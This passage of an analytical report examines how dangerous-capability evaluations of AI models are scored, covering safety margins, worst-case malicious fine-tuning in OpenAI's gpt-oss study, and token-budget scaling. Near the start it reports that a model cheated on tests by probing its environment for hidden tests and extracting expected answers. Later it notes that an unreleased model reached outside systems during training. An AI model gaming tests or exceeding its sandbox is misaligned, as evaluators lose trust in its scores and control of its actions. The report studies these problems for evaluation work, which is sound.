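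Seven months later, the scoring rule mattered much more. In its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In some tasks the model exploited weaknesses in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

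| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can greatly change a long time-horizon estimate.

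METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The time-horizon test had not settled whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far beyond other leading models. METR concluded that it was not, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

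METR's 2024 guidelines suggest another way to handle cheating: if a clear bug lets a model score without doing the task as specified, testers can repair the task and run it again. They could also change the instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Either approach would produce evidence of what the model can do without cheating, though a capable model may find another bug.

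### Who decides that a failure is spurious

Under the guidelines, the people running the evaluation decide which failures are real. When they work for the developer, they have a reason to call failures real, because every correction raises the score and brings the model closer to requiring safeguards. Even small misjudgements can matter. In the example of 40 runs, the score is 55% with spurious failures counted as successes, and reclassifying two failures from "tradeoff" to "spurious" would raise it to the 60% threshold.

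METR's main protection is outside review. A reviewer can read the transcripts and check that every failed run has an explanation, and that the testers either tried to fix the problem or had an acceptable reason not to. This works well for catching a refusal mislabelled as a lack of ability, but less well for tradeoffs, where the guidelines give testers a choice. METR acknowledges that misclassified failures can push the estimate either way, and that some easily fixed limitations may never appear as a specific failure that testers could correct. Testers could reduce their own discretion by publishing the score under every reasonable treatment, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

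Outside testers also depend on the developer for information. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true but did not verify it. If OpenAI had held back a better technique, some of the failures METR took to be real could have been easy to fix.

### How large the margin should be

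Repairing failures accounts only for the improvements that testers can already see, and the safety margin covers the rest. In METR's example protocol, the developer raises the score before comparing it with a threshold, by an amount that depends on the developer's plans. The increase allows for the extra computation if the developer plans to train a larger model, and for the fine-tuning that others might do if it plans to publish the weights.

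METR (2024) estimated how large such gains might be by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. In a simple scaffold, the original model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% ± 2% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release succeeded on 30% ± 6%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

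METR then added better tools and prompts of its own, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, could pick the best. These changes raised the success rate from 30% ± 6% to 38% ± 6%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR took the result as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work.

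A margin of eight points would still change the worked example, because 55% plus 8 is 63%. But if the two error ranges are treated as independent, the true gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points. METR also gave reasons why the eight-point estimate might be too low. It had access only to OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service, left out several obvious techniques and did not focus on dangerous tasks, where the developer may have left more room for improvement. On the other hand, METR chose tasks of a difficulty that suited these models, which may have exaggerated the differences between them.

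Later evidence suggests that an eight-point margin can be too small. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the attacker with $36 gained over 23 points, partly by making several attempts at each puzzle. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict future improvements, measured as compute-equivalent gain, and warned that their work involved a lot of guesswork.

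### How long a margin lasts

A safety margin has to last until the next test, so its size has to match the retesting interval. Companies differ in what they promise about retesting, and even a fixed interval such as Microsoft's six months is little evidence of safety unless the company explains how much improvement it has allowed for between tests.

If time horizons double every *d* months, a margin meant to last *t* months must allow for growth by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). METR's original trend had a doubling time of about seven months, and its later trend had one of about four. Over six months, these give factors of 1.8 and 2.8. With the 89-day doubling time since 2024 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the factor is about 4.1. These trends describe successive models, so they reflect both better training and better elicitation and don't measure how much a single model would improve after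 release.

METR used a margin of this kind for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To project six months of further development, it estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models and used one near the top. It also started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI was already using equally capable models internally. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

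In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the next report on an OpenAI model is the June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The six months were over by then, although METR had carried out a broader risk assessment in February and March. Under METR's standard scoring rule, the new model's estimate was 11.3 hours, which was within the projection, but the other two estimates, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, were far above it. Whether the margin held therefore depends on how one counts cheating. The comparison is also rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, which alone raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

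Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already gone further, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier METR evaluation, according to The Decoder. The same safety margin would have been too small if a regulator had applied it to the whole industry. This does not show that METR's projection was wrong, because METR had based it on OpenAI's models.

METR warned in 2025 that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computation could break the trend. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises a similar problem for models with public weights, since better training methods or scaffolds could radically improve them after the test. Faster research makes this more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi relays METR's finding from an investigation at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before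 (range 1.3 to 3 times). If time horizons also grew twice as fast, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and the margin needed to cover six months would rise from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 8. A developer that kept its old margin would have to retest after three months instead of six.

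## The view that testers should train the model towards the worst case

A safety margin is a guess about how much other people will later improve the model. The third answer is that testers should make those improvements themselves, by training the model on the dangerous task as a well-equipped attacker would and measuring how well it then performs. The case for this is clearest when the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

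A tester who tries fifty prompts gets fifty samples of what one fixed model does, because prompting does not change the weights. Training changes them in whatever direction raises the score. Suppose a model finds a working solution once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no success. A training run of 100,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes at that rate, even before the model improved, and each success would make the model slightly more likely to use that solution again.

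### What each kind of training changes

Making a helpful-only model is the smallest step towards the worst case, because it removes refusals without teaching the model new skills. Attackers who have the weights can do the same cheaply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run those steps.

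In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The examples can remove refusals, show the model how to use a tool, or supply knowledge it lacked. If an expert or a stronger model wrote the examples, the score after fine-tuning partly measures what that expert or stronger model knew.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out the right answer, so the model can find methods its testers didn't think of. But it has to succeed occasionally for training to have something to reinforce. If it succeeds once in ten million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of producing a success, so training will probably have nothing to reinforce unless the checker also rewards partial progress.

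*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's skill and willingness separately, then multiplies them to estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities". Skill is the model's accuracy on harmless questions about hazardous fields, and willingness is the share of harmful requests it complies with. To keep refusals from affecting the accuracy score, the toolkit uses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to give one.

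Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions correctly but complies with only 10% of harmful requests, giving it a score of 7%. Removing refusals might raise compliance to 95% and the score to 66.5% without teaching the model anything about the subject. Further training that raises accuracy to 80% would bring the score to 76%. In this invented example, most of the danger was already present, but testing the released version would not have revealed it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size in two families of older open-weight models.

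### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained a model towards the worst case before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a text-only reasoning model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who knows machine learning, has strong training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget of millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

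This attacker is far richer than the one in the study by Wei and colleagues, who had $36. At the same price of about $4.50 an hour, $1 million buys about 220,000 chip-hours, roughly a tenth of the 2.1 million that the original training run took according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Wallace and colleagues worked on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the High level and they doubted that a little more training would change that. They first used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving performance on general science questions. They then trained two specialised versions:

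- For biology, the model learned to search the web while reasoning. The training data combined public and internal specialist questions with a set of laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.
- For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, with a command line, standard security tools and a browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

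They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below the High level in both fields. For biology they used a helpful-only version of o3. None of the comparison models received malicious fine-tuning.

| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
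|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | Above the baseline of 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Below the expert consensus of 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Below the baseline of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Below the baseline of 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |

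On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The largest change was on the written questions. The released version scored zero because it refused them all, and the trained version beat the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer did not help.

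Training for cyberattack achieved much less. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided, and OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether any model succeeded with hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. The trained version didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

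Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs, and a scaffold in which gpt-oss chose among several next actions. Neither added more than four points. By extrapolating from repeated attempts, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries is practical mainly against software the attacker has copied.

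Many of the remaining failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model misjudged time limits, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it could have kept working. METR's 2024 guidelines classify giving up early as a spurious failure, yet the model still did it after training by a team with OpenAI's resources. Perhaps the habit is harder to fix than METR assumed, or perhaps training on puzzles was the wrong remedy. Either way, a tester who counts such failures as successes is assuming they can be fixed, which is a bolder assumption than it seems.

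### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that even the trained versions did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing model came close to the trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

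The first conclusion had a smaller margin for error than it might appear. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on the one about errors in published protocols, so the conclusion depended heavily on that test. OpenAI was also already treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for the High level in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the trained model came.

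METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the study and made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI acted on 11. In response, it added training data on protocol errors, created a test from unpublished protocols and tried a stronger scaffold. METR made 17 of the recommendations and counted eight of them as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

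The review also left out better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could then download them without paying for the training.

The second conclusion rests on comparing a trained gpt-oss with untrained rivals, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. That errs on the side of caution when judging how much the release adds to what is already available. But relative comparisons let risk build up if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, and Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well. For example, NVIDIA's page for Meta's more recent open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, lists lower scores than Kimi K3's on all six biology and chemistry benchmarks shown. By the relative standard, Muse Glimmer adds little in those fields,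 however dangerous Kimi K3 might be.

### Revealing a skill or teaching one

The main objection to this approach is that training may create the ability it is supposed to measure. Training reveals a skill if the model could already do the task in some circumstances and now does it reliably, but teaches the skill if the ability comes from the training data. A jump in performance after a few examples suggests that the skill was already there, especially if the untrained model sometimes succeeded or the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Slow gains over thousands of examples, limited to similar tasks, suggest that training taught the skill. None of these signs is decisive, and one training run can both reveal existing ability and add to it.

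In the gpt-oss biology study, removing refusals revealed knowledge the model already had, while the browser supplied information from outside it. The protocol exercises could have taught the model a new skill, but it still fell short of the experts on that kind of task. Wallace and colleagues did not report how much each of these contributed, so we can't tell from their results how much the model learned.

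When weights are published, it matters little to the danger whether a skill was taught or revealed, since an attacker can use either. The danger depends on whether the attacker could have taught the model the skill. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so their result may overstate what a novice could do alone.

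The distinction matters more when a developer wants to know whether its release increased the danger. If the same data would make any open-weight model equally dangerous, withholding this one achieves little, and controlling the data might do more. To find out, testers would have to train a rival model in the same way. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to do this for every comparison model.

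### Which developers train for the worst case

As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had tested Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported a short test of whether Qwen2.5 complied with unsafe requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

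OpenAI also makes helpful-only versions of closed models, including ChatGPT agent. Other companies' practice is harder to classify, because "fine-tuning" in a company's list of elicitation methods can mean removing refusals, teaching the model to use a tool or training it in a dangerous skill. Readers need to know which of these a developer did to interpret the model's score.

No one seems to have published an equivalent of the gpt-oss study for the leading open-weight models of 2026, and the 2025 cyber results are a poor guide to them. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader,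 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 helped with offensive tasks without pushback, so a helpful-only version would probably score about the same. Training for skill could matter more. Reinforcement learning can build on partial progress when a model gets well into an attack, but gpt-oss never got that far on its simulated networks. Kimi K3 might therefore improve much more from this training than gpt-oss did, though testers would have to train it to find out.

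### Closed models, cost and hazard

A specially trained version may overstate what ordinary users could get from a closed model, so for most misuse a helpful-only version with good tools is the better test. Wallace and colleagues used helpful-only o3 this way, to estimate the most someone could get from the model by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking questions.

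This reasoning fails if someone steals the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. In several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers broke models' safeguards through such services. A developer that offers fine-tuning should at least test what customers could do with it. Training can also show what a later version might be able to do, but the developer should present that result as a forecast, not as the current model's risk.

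Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for outside testers, who may have neither the computing budget nor access to the weights. OpenAI already had the training system, the specialist data and the staff, but it still tested only one of the two gpt-oss models and used fairly simple scaffolds.

The danger of the training itself is harder to dismiss. A successful run produces a model more dangerous than the one under test, and somebody could steal it. A model trained for cyberattacks also practises them during training and might reach outside systems, as one of OpenAI's unreleased models did in testing. OpenAI kept its trained versions of gpt-oss private and published only an outline of the method. Testers can reduce the danger further by isolating the system and training on harmless stand-ins for the real task, but stand-ins measure the harm less directly. If a model already looks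 close to a threshold, it may be wiser to apply the stronger safeguards without running the training.

### When training fails to help

A training run that raises the score shows that the model can reach the higher level, but if the score stays flat, the model may be unable to learn the skill, or the data, settings or method may have been wrong. Casper and colleagues report that results vary with the learning rate, the number of steps and especially the contents of the dataset. Attackers can also alter a model without ordinary fine-tuning, for example by merging it with another or removing some of its parameters. Testing every combination would cost too much.

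"Worst case" describes the aim of the gpt-oss study better than its results. For the cyber run, Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they say more elaborate scaffolds and specialist tools might have helped. They also did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training, although they thought more training of that kind might add knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. The trials on simulated networks also leave some doubt, because a model that fails 30 independent attempts at one scenario could still have a true success rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

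Testers can make a flat result more informative by applying the same training to another model with a known but hidden ability and checking whether the score recovers. They could also vary the data and settings, continue until progress stops, and publish the whole learning curve. In the gpt-oss study, the gains in biology show that OpenAI's training system could improve a model's score. But those gains came mostly from removing refusals and adding a browser, so they are weak evidence that the same system would have brought out a hidden ability to carry out long cyberattacks.

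## The view that no test finds the ceiling, and the evidence on inference compute

An attacker who can't train a model can still let it work for longer. If a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens and 55% with 10 million, a tester who stops there doesn't know what share it would solve with 100 million. The fourth answer is therefore that testers should publish the score at every budget they tried instead of looking for a maximum. On this view, developers should also add safeguards once a dangerous capability looks possible, without waiting for a test to prove it.

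*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AISI, describes a model's ability as a curve that relates its score to its computing budget. If the curve is still rising when the tester stops, the score is only a lower bound. Attackers choose their own budgets, and they can afford larger ones each time tokens get cheaper. A developer that waits for the model to pass the test within the tester's budget may already have released the capability to anyone with a larger budget.

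This is also a problem for the less demanding approaches. A tester who matches an attacker with 2 million tokens doesn't learn what one with 50 million could do, and an eight-point safety margin is too small if the curve rises another 15 points. How much this matters depends on how far the curves of real models keep rising.

### Twelve models on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment tested three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They also included results that the UK institute had already collected on two cyber tests. These covered ten models on a set of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated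 attack on a company network.

Every model made five attempts at each task, with three simple kinds of help:

- **A large token budget.** The limit for one attempt ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- **Context compaction.** A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once. In the main experiment, when the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary of its earlier work and continued from that. This lets an attempt run much longer, but the model loses any detail that it leaves out of the summary.
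- **Repeated submission.** In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. A second model ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

The main experiment ran everything twice, with different feedback. In one condition, the model learned only that the software had saved its answer. In the other, it learned whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. In the cyber tests, the model always learned whether it had succeeded.

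The table compares scores, averaged over models and both conditions, at the largest budget and at the budget typical of published evaluations. It also gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated from the study's figures, because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
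|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | Opus 4.6; also Opus 4 with feedback |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Some, with no clear pattern |
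| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Not given | 50 million | Not given | Not given | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Not given | Three of five |

For each tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gained almost as much as FrontierMath. Its total gain looks small because its largest budget was only 1.4 times the typical one. The starting point also explains why AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues find little left to gain beyond typical budgets, which were already large.

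The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied by about ±11 and ±10 points, nearly as much as the average gains. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, all public, so the newer models may have seen some in training.

The bar for "still improving" is also low. McFadyen and colleagues converted the gain from the last doubling of the budget to a gain per tenfold increase, by dividing it by log₁₀(2), and called the curve flat if the result was below one point. A model therefore counted as improving if the last doubling added about 0.3 points, which is about one extra success on 71 puzzles with five attempts each.

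Other results suggest that the rise on cyber puzzles is real. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

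HealthBench is the main exception, since every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. That doesn't prove medical questions have a ceiling there. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so they couldn't look anything up, and another language model marked their answers. McFadyen and colleagues treat every flat curve as a result of their own set-up, which used one simple scaffold throughout.

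### What a small budget hides

McFadyen and colleagues also examined what newer models do better. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed (The Last Ones was excluded because it is a single task), and succeeded more consistently on five, but used significantly fewer tokens per success on only four. A tester who keeps last year's token budget may therefore miss much of this year's progress, because much of it is on hard tasks that need many tokens.

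A fixed token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person one minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Folkerts and colleagues described this test in a 2026 study of multi-step cyberattacks. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to removing data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues cite the study for the finding that differences between leading models often show up more clearly at high budgets. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, while Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview levelled off near the top, completing fewer than 32 steps on average.

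The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. The UK institute estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. One recent model's horizon on cyber puzzles rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If a developer bases its safety margin on the low-budget trend, the margin will be too small for attackers who can spend more.

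If a model's success rate levels off near 100% as its token budget grows, that doesn't reveal a ceiling either, because the tester has no harder tasks to offer. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of puzzles, even with 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take a person up to 12 hours.

Large token budgets cost less than their size suggests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the UK institute paid an average of about $10 per attempt and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 per model. Under the assumptions used earlier in this report, a novice with €500 could afford only 500,000 tokens per attempt. At the institute's maximum of $60 per attempt, and treating a euro as a dollar, the same person could pay for eight attempts of up to 50 million tokens. They would need API access,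 since a chat product would limit them much sooner.

### When more tokens do not help

A model that keeps hitting its token limit may be stuck rather than in need of a higher limit. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe tests by an international network of government institutes. For the cyber part, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open-source models ten attempts at each of 40 professional puzzles from Cybench and 79 puzzles from Intercode. The testers first limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and later raised the limit to 5 million.

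One model, labelled Model E, used up its tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, and it still solved only about one puzzle in ten. The testers used their records to work out how it would have scored with lower limits, and found that the gains had tailed off before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues conclude that the model was using its tokens on unproductive approaches. The other model hit the limit in only 19% of its failures; it usually gave up first.

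This one doubling is a narrow test. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the rise were steady, each doubling would add about five points, or two of the 40 Cybench puzzles. But Model E's curve had been nearly flat for some time, so even a much larger budget probably wouldn't have helped much. AISI found that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, and that this began to change with models released around November 2025. Both results can be right for the models tested. Testers should look at how many more tasks a model solves when the limit rises, which is far more informative than how often it hits the limit.

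*Beyond Success Rate*, the July 2026 study that compared security agents at fixed costs, found that extra spending improved results more often on attack tasks than on defence tasks. The attack tasks came from Cybench, and the defence tasks were 31 questions about two security incidents, which agents had to answer by searching computer logs. The researchers used completed runs to work out what each model would have scored if it had stopped at $0.80 per task instead of at the full limit.

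| Model | Attack: score at $0.80 and at the full limit | Defence: score at $0.80 and at the full limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% and 74.4% | 91.3% and 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% and 86.3% | 73.0% and 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% and 94.0% | 74.1% and 81.0% |

The researchers also reran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defence questions with a limit of $4.20 instead of $2.10. Its score rose by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5, by contrast, gained more from extra spending on defence than on attack, perhaps because it had already solved nearly all the attack puzzles.

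Some of the defence scores also came from memory. Without any tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone, probably because the incidents had been public for years. A model that remembers many of the answers has less to gain from a longer investigation.

Feedback on final answers can't explain the difference, because the defence test revealed a hint after each wrong answer. Feedback during the work may matter more. An attacking agent often finds out at once that a command has failed and can try something else, while an agent searching logs can miss the important entry and keep collecting plausible but useless evidence. The finding suggests that evaluators should not set the same token budget for every kind of danger.

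### Fifty attempts, and who can check them

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and an attacker runs 50 independent attempts. The chance that they all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so an attacker who can recognise a success has about a 92% chance of finding one. If they can't recognise it, they have to pick one of the 50 results at random, and their chance is still 5%.

The independence of attempts matters as much as recognition. A model could average 5% because it solves every task once in 20 attempts, or because it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, 50 attempts at each task solve no more tasks than one attempt does. Real models fall somewhere in between. In the exercise reported by Seah and colleagues, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for one model and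 57% for the other).

An attacker can also split the same number of tokens among several short attempts instead of making one long one. Across the models tested by McFadyen and colleagues, a single long attempt solved 42% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, while ten shorter ones found at least one right answer for 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was only from 67% to 70%. Newer models made better use of one long attempt and benefited less from the split, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath. A tester therefore can't assume that splitting the budget will always improve results.

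Allowing several answers within an attempt raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. This feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16 points with feedback and 13 without, but it had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

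Even the condition without feedback was generous, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model could identify which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a second model could often choose among the answers well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

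So testers need to ask who would get such feedback in real life. Attackers can retry freely on a program they have copied, but 50 attempts at one company's live network would probably alert its defenders. A criminal who doesn't mind which company they break into could still try 50 companies once each, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would again be 92%.

Feedback is much scarcer in biology and chemistry. Fifty answers with a 5% success rate would contain two or three correct ones, but identifying them would require an expert or an experiment, and experiments take time and money and might attract attention. A tester who counts a task as solved when any of 50 answers is correct would therefore overstate the danger from a beginner, though perhaps not from a professional.

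AI research inside a company is at the other extreme, because software can score many experiments automatically. A model working there, with or without permission, could get quick feedback on thousands of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to explain why their choice of feedback fits the scenario. Where the scenario is uncertain, testers could report scores with and without feedback.

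### Extending the curve

Testers who can't afford the largest token budgets can try to predict the result from smaller ones. Suppose a model scores 20% with 1 million tokens, 35% with 10 million and 50% with 100 million. It gains 15 points for each tenfold increase, so its predicted score with *B* million tokens is 20 + 15 log₁₀(*B*). This reaches 60% when log₁₀(*B*) = 40/15, or at about 460 million tokens.

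If 60% were the threshold for safeguards, a tester who stopped at 100 million tokens would report a model 10 points below it. An attacker paying $60 per 50 million tokens, the top of the UK institute's range, could reach the threshold for about $550 per attempt. This is the fourth view's best argument for publishing the whole curve, because the 50% score alone doesn't show how many more tokens the model would need to reach the threshold.

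But the trend may not hold. It must end by about 215 billion tokens, where it would reach 100%. It could flatten much earlier if the remaining tasks need knowledge that the model doesn't have, or if the model's summaries lose details that it needs later. If the next tenfold increase in tokens added 10 points instead of 15, the model would need 1 billion tokens to reach 60%. Three data points can't rule that out, especially when each comes from few attempts. The curve could also turn upwards if many tasks share an obstacle that the model eventually overcomes.

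Forecasting from runs with small token budgets is still an open problem, and AISI is developing methods for it. The institute is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for a test by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks when it gets more tokens. Readers can't attempt a forecast from many published results because the token limit is missing. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the five non-cyber benchmarks, including research papers, company reports and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

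### Acting before there is proof

The second half of the fourth view is a rule for decisions, and developers have sometimes followed it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include tighter security for the model's weights and measures against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for these protections in earlier models. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied them without having established that the model needed them.

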